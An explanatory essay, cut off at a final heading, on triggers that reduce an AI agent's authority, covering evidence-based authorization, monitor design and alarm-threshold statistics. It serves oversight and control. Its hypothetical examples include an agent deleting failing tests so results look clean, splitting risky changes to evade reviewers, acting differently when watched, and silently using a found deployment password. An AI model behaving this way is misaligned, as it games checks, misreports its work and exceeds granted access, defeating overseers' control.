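# Triggers for reducing the autonomy of AI systems

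## What it means for an AI system to lose authority

An AI agent is a software system, with one or more AI models inside it, that acts in some environment: it edits files, runs code, sends messages. The people who put an agent to work decide which of these actions it may take on its own. They tend to start small and allow more once they have seen how the agent behaves. What they have granted they can also take back, and a regression trigger is a rule for doing so that they fix beforehand: when some observation reaches a stated level, the agent's authority falls. ("Regression" here means a step back to a lower level of authority. It has nothing to do with the statistical method, nor with what programmers call a regression, which is a fault that an update brings in.)

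Suppose a company has an agent that does 1,000 software-maintenance tasks a day, such as replacing an outdated library or repairing a failing test. The company can give it any of four levels of authority. At the lowest level, the agent may only propose a change, which an engineer must enter by hand if they want to use it. At the second, it may open the change for review by adding it to the shared code repository as a candidate, which engineers can test and then accept or reject. At the third, it may merge the change into the main copy of the code, which everyone else builds on. At the highest, it may deploy that main copy to the machines that serve customers.

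An engineer can easily discard a bad proposal, but a bad deployment can reach customers before anyone has looked at it. Reviewing every change, however, takes a lot of time. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 changes a day require about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for some twenty-one people. The company therefore has strong reasons both to let the agent merge changes itself and to want a dependable way to revoke that permission.

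### Capability, authority and autonomy

An AI system's authority is what its principals, the people it acts for, permit it to do without further approval. This can be narrower than its capability, which is what it is able to do. The maintenance agent, for example, may be able to deploy software but have authority only to propose changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats authority as a reversible state that should follow the evidence currently supporting it. Authority can shrink and recover, but it cannot exceed an authority ceiling, the maximum the principals have declared for the agent under the grant. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose evaluation assumed a certain range of market conditions. If a severe disruption takes the market outside that range, the agent still has the same model, strategy and credentials,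 but the evaluation no longer supports letting it trade alone. Its authority might then shrink to smaller positions or to recommendations only.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may also have technical access that exceeds its authorization, or may influence a person who holds the right to decide, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. If the company tells the maintenance agent to stop deploying but leaves the deployment password in the agent's configuration, the agent loses permission to deploy but can still do so.

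*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes authority, which is the set of decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it carries them out. An autonomy level is a named step on a scale of that independence. An agent that may only propose changes but works through the night unsupervised has little authority and a good deal of autonomy. Autonomy is low when an engineer supervises the agent and chooses each task, even if the agent may deploy without asking.

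Researchers disagree about whether autonomy is a property of the AI system or of the arrangement around it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The definition affects what a trigger has to change. If autonomy were purely a capacity, the only way to reduce it would be to make the system worse at its work, whereas if it is a matter of design, changing the rules is enough.

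Feng and colleagues hold the model, its tools, its working environment and the user's request constant, and vary only the user's role. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a report | The whole workflow |
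| Collaborator (level 2) | User and agent agree on a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant (level 3) | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
| Approver (level 4) | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot clear or an action that needs consent | The user supplies missing passwords and approves or refuses consequential actions |
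| Observer (level 5) | The agent makes every decision | The user can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent in the bottom row is no more capable than the agent in the top one. Feng and colleagues support this point with sketches, not experiments, but there is some evidence from actual use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest unassisted work sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies the company's own product, and session length is only a rough measure of autonomy. Still, the rise was fairly steady across model releases, and if better models alone had caused it, one would expect a jump at each release. Anthropic also thinks its models could handle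 more autonomy than they exercise.

The roles are less distinct than a table suggests. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks to approve carries much the same risk as one that needs no click. An approver who faces hundreds of requests a day may well stop reading them. Changing the user's role from observer to approver therefore reduces the agent's freedom only if the user has the time and knowledge to refuse requests.

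An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust separately to each skill. On the same call, a sales agent may be free to assess potential customers but only allowed to draft its side of a contract negotiation. Likewise, the maintenance agent could lose the right to merge changes to the payment code but keep the right to merge changes to documentation.

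A scale of autonomy levels does not specify when an agent should move between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) criticizes existing scales for this and sets out conditions for moving in each direction. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that researchers rarely specify or measure the policy that sets an agent's authority based on an estimate of its condition.

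### Signals, monitors and triggers

A signal is an observation that bears on whether an AI system's current authority is still justified. A monitor, which can be an engineer, an ordinary program, or another AI model, looks for signals and raises an alarm. A trigger connects the alarm to a consequence. For example, if two merged changes cause outages within a week, a trigger might reduce the maintenance agent's authority from merging changes to opening them for review.

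An agent's reports about itself are a weak signal. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions of coding agents and found 322 items that an agent had marked as complete after editing code. For 186 of them, or 57.8%, the record showed no verification between the edit and the mark. That does not show that the work was bad, and 45 sessions is a small sample, but a monitor that only counted completed items would have included all 322, even those with no recorded verification.

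A monitor can raise a false alarm, miss a real problem, or detect one late. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and results in lost work. The detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between the start of a problem and the alarm. If an agent spreads 1,000 tasks evenly over 24 hours, it does 250 of them at its old level of authority during a six-hour delay.

When the trigger fires, the agent enters a fallback state, a reduced mode that its designers chose because entering it does little harm. An agent that simply stops halfway through a deployment, for example, may leave half the company's machines on the new version and half on the old. A better fallback would have the agent complete or undo the deployment under supervision, and after that limit it to submitting changes for review. Pairing a condition with a prepared fallback is older than AI agents. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026)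 traces the practice to runtime enforcement, a family of techniques in which a system switches to a fallback when a safety condition fails.

There are four kinds of signal. One is an alignment failure, which is behaviour that pursues something the principals did not want. If the maintenance agent deletes a failing test so that the results look clean, that is an alignment failure; if it reports that it cannot repair the test, that is a failure of skill. Another is concerning reasoning, which appears in the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The trace might contain a plan to split one risky change into several small ones so that reviewers will not notice it.

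The agent may also meet a situation unlike those it was tested in. For example, the company might buy a smaller firm whose software is in a programming language the agent has never handled. Driving systems are similarly approved only for stated roads and weather. Engineers call a lasting change of this kind distribution shift, and a single strange case an out-of-distribution input. The remaining kind of signal is self-modification, which is any lasting change a system makes to what determines its later decisions, whether or not it rewrites code. An agent that saves a note to its memory that a certain security check is safe to skip has changed how it will handle every later task in which it consults that note.

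An unfamiliar language or a new note in memory may be harmless, and a trigger that responds to either is not a finding of misconduct. The trigger may still reduce the agent's authority, for a reason that Shajari's distinction between valid and applicable evidence explains. Old test results can be genuine but concern a different situation, or an agent that has since changed in a relevant way. Feng and colleagues apply the same idea in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply for renewal.

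### What a reduction of authority is not

Shutdown stops the agent altogether. A user in the observer role of Feng and colleagues' scheme has no other control, and so must either tolerate an agent they doubt or do without its work. Reducing the agent's authority is a middle option. The maintenance agent that loses the right to merge can still propose 1,000 changes a day, and its principals can keep watching how it behaves.

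Reducing an AI system's authority changes what the system is allowed to do, while retraining changes the system itself, usually by adjusting the numerical weights that produce its behaviour. Because a reduction of authority leaves the weights unchanged, it can take effect at once and the principals can reverse it just as quickly, but it does not correct the system's underlying tendencies. An agent that deletes inconvenient tests will presumably still be inclined to delete them after it loses the right to merge code. Retraining does not by itself restore lost authority, because the principals need new evidence about how the changed system behaves.

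When a company pauses development, it stops training a new model or delays its release, but agents already at work may carry on as before. A regression trigger applies to a particular system under a particular grant of authority, and it can fire while the rest of the company's work continues.

Someone else must make the decisions the agent loses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and a trigger reverses that transfer. If the maintenance agent drops from merging changes to opening them for review, the company's engineers are again responsible for those 167 hours of reading from the same day. If nobody has arranged staff for the extra work, the trigger will produce either a long queue or careless approvals.

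### Where the idea came from

Roboticists were working on adjustable autonomy in the 1990s. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) proposes a rover for a crewed NASA mission. The rover would drive itself over dull ground and hand control to an astronaut where the terrain becomes treacherous or interesting. Full manual control was impractical because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, too long for steering a rover from Earth over a lengthy mission, and the crew on Mars would have little time to spare. Full autonomy was beyond the technology of the time.

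Dorais and colleagues defined adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to move among many levels of autonomy while it operates. A user, another system or the autonomous system itself may make the change. They noted that "level" can refer to how complex a command the system executes, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, when it overrides manual control, or how long it operates alone. A single adjustment can therefore widen a system's authority in one respect and narrow it in another, as when the company lets the maintenance agent merge more kinds of change, but only during office hours. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) later described the usual method of adjusting autonomy as imposing or relaxing constraints on what the system may do by itself, which is close to what a regression trigger does.

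Early researchers also proposed rules for when an agent should hand over control. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists several: when uncertainty is high, when a mistake could do significant harm, when the agent lacks the ability to decide, or when the expected benefit of handing over exceeds that of deciding alone. The researchers tried such ideas in their own group at the University of Southern California, which for more than six months used Electric Elves, a team of software agents that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. A rigid rule, under which an agent either decided alone or asked its user and waited, failed badly because the user might not answer and everyone else's plans depended on the reply. The replacement let an agent plan a sequence of steps, such as trying to decide, telling the others that the meeting would be late,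 and then asking its user.

In Electric Elves, the agent mostly used its own reasoning to decide when to give up control. That is sensible when the agent lacks information, as when it did not know where its user was. It is much less sensible when the doubt is about the agent's goals, because the decision then relies on the judgement being questioned. Even with lunch orders at stake, some users wanted more say, and the researchers added constraints that could force or forbid particular actions regardless of the agent's reasoning.

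Computer security controls a system's authority from outside the system. Classic access control checks a permission once, before granting access. *The UCON<sub>ABC</sub> Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a more general scheme, usage control, which can repeat the check while the permission is in use and end that use immediately. The check can also cover conditions unrelated to the user, such as whether the system is under attack. If an alarm went off at noon, usage control could stop the maintenance agent immediately, whereas classic access control would let it keep merging until evening because its credentials had passed in the morning. Park and Sandhu noted that such ongoing checks were rare in practice at the time.

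Shajari places the newer work on AI agents in this tradition, but goes beyond usage control's decision about whether a particular use may continue and asks how much freedom of action the evidence still supports. So far this approach has been tested only in a prototype that governs a trading agent connected to a simulated broker.

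## Writing down what justifies the present authority

To decide when the maintenance agent should lose authority, the company needs to know why the agent has it. Suppose the company lets the agent merge its own changes because engineers accepted 97% of its changes without correction during a three-month trial in which it could only open changes for review. That record justifies the present arrangement only if the agent still runs on the same model and works on similar code, and if the engineers actually read what they accepted. The company can write down these assumptions and, for each one, what it would see if the assumption stopped being true. It can then use those observations as triggers.

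A company that doesn't write down what justifies an AI system's present authority will probably set its triggers on things it already measures, such as crashes and error rates. Those triggers would not react if the company bought a firm whose language was unfamiliar to the system, because the unfamiliar language may not cause a crash on the first day.

### How authority follows from evidence

Shajari derives an agent's authority in three steps. The first is to sort the evidence. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it is both valid and applicable. Valid(*e*, *t*) means that the evidence is genuine and has not expired. Applicable(*e*, *X*) means that the current situation, *X*, meets the assumptions on which the evidence depends. *X* covers the agent's configuration, the services and data it relies on, outside conditions, the people around it and its recent behaviour. The maintenance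 agent's trial record will still be an accurate account of the trial in two years, so it may well remain valid, but it is not applicable to code unlike the code in the trial.

Evidence that passes both tests supports claims such as "this model is reliable enough for this work". A written profile for the field lists the evidence each claim needs. A policy then turns the supported claims into permissions. Shajari writes these permissions as a function of five inputs: the authority ceiling, the current state, the evidence that counts, the claims it supports and the policy. The permissions cannot exceed the ceiling, however good the evidence becomes.

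Shajari's sample specification for a trading agent shows how the steps connect. Evaluation E-17 supports two claims, that the agent's model is sound and that its trading strategy is sound, assuming the market is in a normal or elevated state, the agent runs model version M1, and the market data is no more than 30 seconds old. For the agent to trade real money on its own, an overall claim that autonomous trading is safe must also hold. That claim holds only if nine lower claims hold, including the two that rest on E-17.

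In one test, Shajari moved the market into a state that the evaluation had not covered, without changing the agent's model, instructions, tools or credentials. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market changed, E-17 remained valid but no longer applied, so the two claims lost their support, and so did the overall claim. The policy then cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading. The agent could only propose orders for a simulated account, and a human had to approve them. When the market returned to normal, E-17 applied again and the agent got its authority back.

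The company needed to show only that it no longer had grounds for believing the agent would trade well, not that the agent was trading badly or was likely to. This makes the trigger much easier to defend than an accusation, and much quicker to act on, because the owners can observe market volatility within seconds but might need weeks of losses to show that a strategy has stopped working.

Some rules can restrict an agent's authority regardless of the evidence about the agent. If the exchange halts trading, Shajari's specification removes permission to place orders directly, whatever the evaluation results. The maintenance company could similarly forbid all merging during a holiday sale without evaluating the agent.

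The policy step deserves more suspicion than the other two. Shajari tested two policies on the same agent, with the same evidence and the same market change. In both cases, the overall safety claim lost its support. The cautious policy restricted the agent to making proposals of up to $1,000, while the more tolerant one let it keep trading live on its own with a $5,000 limit. Shajari presents this difference as a feature, since owners differ in how much risk they accept. But it also means that an organization can keep an excellent record of its evidence and still have triggers that do very little to reduce an agent's autonomy.

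### What the trading tests covered

Shajari ran 48 tests on the trading profile across six scenarios, including the market change and the two policies. In another scenario, replacing the agent's model with a less thoroughly assessed one reduced the agent's authority. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard correctly had no effect. When the system had approved an order before a reduction in authority, a version counter stopped the order from going through afterwards. In the remaining scenario, the system refused actions that the owner had never authorized.

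All the tests took place in one simulated domain. Shajari designed the framework, wrote the software and chose the scenarios, so the tests show that the software does what its designer intended, but not how often it would be right about real agents. Shajari also did not compare it with a well-built competing system, such as one in which developers list by hand which events should cancel which permissions.

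A more serious gap for anyone designing triggers is that the tests fed each change directly to the software, so no monitor had to detect that the market had become abnormal. The experiments therefore don't measure how many changes a real monitor would miss or how long it would take to report the others. The old authority stays in force until a change reaches the software. Recalculating authority is fast by comparison, taking less than four microseconds in a benchmark that ran the same engine on a security-operations profile.

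The tests also don't show that E-17 had the right three assumptions. If its success also depended on, say, low interest rates, the software would have kept relying on it after rates rose.

### Written conditions in driving and in safety cases

Makers of automated vehicles have worked from written conditions for years. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. A system for motorway traffic jams might be designed for divided roads, speeds below 60 kilometres an hour, daylight and no heavy rain.

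Leaving the domain is a trigger even if the car has made no mistake. When a car with conditional automation (level 3 in the standard) is about to leave its domain, it signals the human to take over. A car with high automation (level 4) must be able to bring itself to a safe condition, for instance by stopping at the roadside, if nobody takes over.

The maintenance company can copy this arrangement, but its own domain will be harder to describe. A car can sense rain and read a speedometer, and a program can check what programming language a file is in, but it can't directly check whether something is "an ordinary maintenance task". The company has to replace that phrase with things a program can check, such as how many files a change modifies or whether it alters the login system, and accept that these only roughly match what it meant.

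Safety cases are another source of conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. Someone designing triggers can use the premises of such an argument to decide what to monitor. If the conclusion is that the maintenance agent may merge changes, and one premise is that automated tests catch most faulty changes, then a fall in the share of faults the tests catch should cast doubt on the conclusion.

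This applies during training as well as after release, because a model in training may also have tools and network access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then tightened sandboxing (isolating programs from other systems), network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. A safety case for such testing would presumably include isolation as a premise. The developer could then decide before testing began what work a breach would suspend and who would have to agree before it resumed.

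A safety case is more useful for deciding when to reduce an AI system's autonomy if its premises are specific. The premise "the agent is well aligned", for example, does not identify anything a monitor could look for.

### A trigger table for the maintenance agent

The company can start with assumptions about factors outside the model. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends concentrating on these because researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. The three factors it names are the deployment context (the use and the setting), affordances (the opportunities the environment gives the system to affect the world) and permissions. It recommends granting only the permissions a task needs, which also shortens the list of assumptions. If the maintenance agent cannot reach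 the payment code, the company need not assume anything about how the agent would treat that code.

The advice is a sensible place to start because outside factors are usually easier to observe. But following it alone would leave out beliefs about the agent's own conduct, which the trial record also supports. The table below includes both. It assumes that the agent is currently allowed to merge changes and that the company wants to be able to restrict it to opening them for review, or only to proposing them.

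| Assumption behind the present authority | Visible sign that it has failed | Monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the model and instructions used in the trial | The version on record differs from the version in use | A program that compares the two before each task | All changes go to review until engineers repeat the relevant tests |
| The code is in languages the trial covered | A change includes a file in another language | A file-type check | That change goes to review; the agent keeps merging the others |
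| The agent repairs code and leaves failing tests in place | A change deletes, skips or weakens a test | A program that compares the tests before and after; an engineer reads what it flags | All changes go to review while engineers examine earlier merges |
| Merged changes rarely cause outages | Two merged changes cause outages within a week | The engineers who trace each outage to its cause | All changes go to review |
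| The agent does not plan to avoid scrutiny | Its reasoning trace contains a plan to hide a risky change from reviewers | A second model that reads the traces; an engineer confirms | The agent may only propose changes |
| The agent's memory holds only notes that engineers have approved | A new or altered note appears | A program that watches the memory store | The note is set aside; tasks that have already used it go to review |
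| An engineer can undo a bad merge within an hour | Nobody is on call, or a practice reversal takes too long | The staff rota and a monthly drill | No merging until cover returns |
| The monitors are working | A monitor has sent no report for ten minutes | A separate program that expects regular reports | Treat the assumption that the silent monitor was checking as failed |

The responses vary in size because the assumptions support different amounts of authority. A file in an unfamiliar language casts doubt on one change, while a plan to deceive reviewers casts doubt on all the reviews the agent has passed, including those in the trial. Moving the agent back to review would be a poor response to such a plan, because its authority would then depend on the check it had planned to defeat.

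The trigger in the first row would fire at every routine update unless the company also drew up a transition envelope, a list of changes that leave the grant in force. In the fourth row, "two outages within a week" is a guess, and the company would have to work out a threshold that suits its own rate of outages. The seventh row applies even if the agent is as reliable on a public holiday as on a working day, because its mistakes last longer when nobody is there to reverse them.

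The last row is easy to forget. Without it, a broken monitor looks the same as a well-behaved agent.

Some assumptions will not fit into the table because their failure has no visible sign. For example, the trial record supports the agent's authority only if the agent behaves the same way when it knows engineers will read its work as when it knows they will not. Shajari acknowledges that an agent able to tell evaluation from normal operation may behave differently in each, but Shajari's model does not represent this problem. Such an agent's test results could be genuine, recent and from the right conditions, and still make it look better than it is. For an assumption like this, the company can either create a sign, for instance by having engineers examine a random sample of merged changes without the agent's knowledge, or grant less authority than the trial record seems to support.

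### Warning levels for AI in general

The company may also rely on beliefs about AI systems other than its own. For example, it might have thought secret sabotage by coding agents was too rare to guard against, and reports from elsewhere could prove it wrong. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, offers a scale for tracking such reports. The paper borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the behaviour that would precede a threat (indicators) and then look for documented cases of it (indications).

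Their list has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The levels depend on where these indicators appear and how they combine. A level can have several criteria, and meeting some of them is usually enough.

| Level | What observers have seen |
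|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that converge on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in production |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; or indications that have become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
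| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects spreading through connected systems |

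Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world is at. But in their review they report all seven indicators in production deployments as well as in experiments, which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1.

The scale is incomplete as a set of triggers. Words such as "widespread" and "isolated" have no numerical definitions, so two careful readers could easily disagree by a level. The scale is meant to help officials and companies agree on when to escalate, but it doesn't include a response for each level, and its designers leave specific countermeasures to later publications. A company that wants to use it must decide what to change when the level rises from 2 to 3. Perhaps it would require a fresh trial for any agent with permission to deploy.

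Any automatic reduction of authority should take effect before the upper levels are reached. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond.

For a single company, the most useful part of the scale may be that it counts indicators that occur together. Suppose the maintenance agent finds a deployment password, uses it, and leaves this out of its report. That would be both unauthorized acquisition of resources and deception. Engineers who treated these as separate minor incidents might send a few changes to review, but two indicators in the same system would meet one of the criteria for level 3. The company could add a rule that if any two rows in its table about the agent's conduct fire in the same week, they produce a larger reduction in autonomy than either would alone.

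### Conditions nobody listed

One objection is that the company cannot list every assumption its trial depended on, and the failure that causes harm may well be one that nobody thought of.

Shajari's answer is to deny by default. An agent may take a consequential action only if its owner has explicitly permitted it, so an action that nobody considered is forbidden. In the tests, the trading agent had permission to trade certain shares, and the system stopped two other requests before they reached the broker. It refused an order for options because they were outside the agent's scope, and a trade in a structured derivative, an entirely new kind of action, because no one had authorized it.

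The same rule works for conditions if the company lists the ones it allows instead of the ones it forbids. E-17 applied in "normal" and "elevated" markets. The market in the disruption test was neither, so the evidence stopped applying without anyone needing to foresee that disruption. Similarly, the second row of the maintenance table names the languages from the trial, and a change involving any other language goes to review, even if that language did not exist when the company drew up the table.

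Default denial does not help with a factor that nobody thought to monitor. The trading software ignored the change of dashboard theme because the specification listed no evidence that depended on it. It would have ignored a change in interest rates for the same reason. Shajari acknowledges that the experiments do not show that the software responds correctly when the specification omits a dependency.

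Two cruder measures partly fill the gap. The company can have its trial record expire after, say, six months, so that the agent must requalify for its authority under the conditions at that time. The company can also monitor results, as in the row on outages, because outages may still rise if the tests have become unreliable for a reason no one imagined. Both measures work late, since the expiry date may be months away when the problem starts and an outage is already a harm.

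Denying by default also creates a lot of work for engineers. If one in twenty of the maintenance agent's 1,000 daily tasks involves something unlisted, engineers must review 50 changes a day, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. If the unlisted condition affects every task, as a new model version would, the reviews take the full 167 hours. Denial may also delay urgent work. A security fix in an unlisted language could wait overnight for a person to approve it while attackers exploit the fault.

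These costs put pressure on whoever maintains the list. The quickest way to stop the refusals is to replace "Python and Java" with "any language", but then the rule no longer limits which languages the agent can use. Shajari suggests a slower route, which is to evaluate an unlisted action and gather evidence that the agent can handle it before authorizing it. The owner must also explicitly raise the ceiling, because an action the owner never declared lies outside it. For the maintenance agent, that might mean having engineers review its first 200 changes in the new language before adding the language to the list. The company has to be willing to pay for about 33 hours of review each time its software changes in a way the trial did not cover.

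## Setting the level at which an alarm counts

Most monitors produce a number, such as a model's estimate of how suspicious a change looks. The company has to pick the number at which the agent loses authority. That choice should depend on the monitor's accuracy, how rare real problems are, how much harm a needless reduction does, and how often the monitor runs.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one in 10,000 of the maintenance agent's tasks is a serious failure, such as a merged change that quietly disables a security check. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound tasks. The agent does 10,000 tasks in ten days. On average, one of them is a serious failure, which the monitor will probably flag. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100. Although most people would call this monitor very good, the probability that an alarm is real is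 only 0.95/(0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.94%.

The base rate is the share of tasks that fail. When it is very low, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate, as happens in medical screening for rare diseases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to courts that flag defendants as likely to commit violence. At a low base rate, catching more failures hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct, while reducing false alarms increases it a lot. Suppose 1 in 10,000 tasks fails and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Catching every failure would raise the share of correct alarms to only 0.99%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, with no change in the catch rate, would raise it to nearly 9%.

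Test results can hide this because researchers often test monitors on sets of runs with many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor to detect when customer-service agents stop before the job is done and report no error. It caught 63% of failures, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs. About 98% of its alarms were correct, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. They calculated that only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. A company choosing a monitor should ask for the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, then use the failure rate of its own runs to calculate what share of alarms would be correct.

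### What an alarm has to justify

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real. If the company reduces the agent's authority and the alarm was false, it pays *C*, the cost of a needless reduction. If the alarm was real, it avoids *L*, the loss that the reduction prevents. The reduction pays on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Different responses to the same alarm have different costs, so they need different probabilities. The hours in this table are invented.

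| Response | Cost if needless (*C*) | Loss prevented if justified (*L*) | *L*/*C* | Worth doing if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one change until an engineer has read it | 10 minutes | 167 hours of repairs | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Stop the agent for a day | 200 hours of delayed work | 4,000 hours of repairs | 20 | 4.8% |

An alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real justifies holding the change but not stopping the agent. The monitor raises about ten alarms a day, so holding every flagged change takes engineers about 100 minutes a day. If each alarm stopped the agent for a day, the agent would hardly ever run.

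Anthropic uses a similar division in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that checks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. A block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the work. The program stops the agent and calls a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent, so a rule that ended the session at the first block would cut short most sessions of that length.

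*L* includes only the loss that can still be prevented when the alarm arrives. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms by restoring the same moment many times and trying different responses. One monitor caught 88% of failures on a main test, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when most of the time had passed. Stopping and restarting the robot on each alarm would have been worthwhile only if fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts set off a false alarm. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had tuned the monitor for 5%. Even with a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%.

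The researchers then kept the alarms but replaced the restart with a milder response, in which the arm paused, sometimes released the object, and drew back. This cut the net cost of intervening by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main tests no real monitor did demonstrably better than leaving the robot alone. Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, in which the robot wasted time but broke nothing, so *L* was small. The ratio of *L* to the cost of intervening is very different for an agent that can corrupt customer data, so the result is a reason to calculate the break-even point rather than give up monitoring.

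### Adding a second monitor

Odds make it easy to combine monitors. Before any alarm, the odds that a task is a serious failure are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the monitor's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the monitor is to fire on a failure as on a sound task. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95, so the odds become 95 to 9,999, the same 0.94% probability as before. If a second, equally accurate monitor also fires and its errors are independent of the first's, the company multiplies by 95 again. The odds become 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47%, which is ample reason to stop the agent.

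Independence here means that the second monitor fires on only 1% of the sound tasks that set off the first. If both monitors run on the same model and the same odd-looking code sets off both, the second will fire on nearly all of those tasks, and the probability will stay near 0.94%. Even if the second monitor repeats only half of the first's false alarms, the probability rises to just 1.8%.

Shared errors seem to be common. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that the errors of language models are correlated. Naagarajan and Streif compared a monitor that read an agent's internal activity with one that read its text. Both monitors missed the same 36 of the 144 failures, while their separate miss rates would predict about 24 shared misses if their errors were independent. This result covers misses, not false alarms. Two models reading the same transcript would presumably share more errors,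 since these monitors read quite different things.

A human reviewer may add less protection than expected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Humans stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 expected if their decisions were independent of the classifier's. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to protect, so the figures may understate how well a careful engineer would do. Still, the decline suggests that people may miss real alarms if a trigger sends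 them 100 false ones for each real one.

Waiting for two monitors to agree also lets more failures through. Two independent monitors that each catch 95% of failures will both fire on only 90.25%, so misses nearly double. Anthropic's classifier shows the same tradeoff. Its quick first stage wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines flagged actions and reduces wrong blocks to 0.4%, but misses rise from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The company could use different rules for different responses, holding a change when either monitor fires and stopping the agent only when both do.

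### Checking again and again

The company will also want to know whether the agent is getting worse overall. Suppose the company runs a statistical test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, even if the agent has not changed.

That calculation treats the days as independent. When they overlap or resemble each other, the figure is lower but still too high. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what he describes as standard industry practice for monitoring a model that grades other models' work. Re-running a 5% test on the latest results after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found a smaller effect for a detector meant to flag 5% of an agent's calls. At least one call was flagged in 59% of episodes,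 compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent, because flags clustered in the same episodes.

The simplest fix is to make the daily test stricter. If each day's test has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 days stays below 5%. But the company has to choose the number of days in advance, and a test that strict will be slow to detect a real decline.

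### A test that stays valid whenever someone looks

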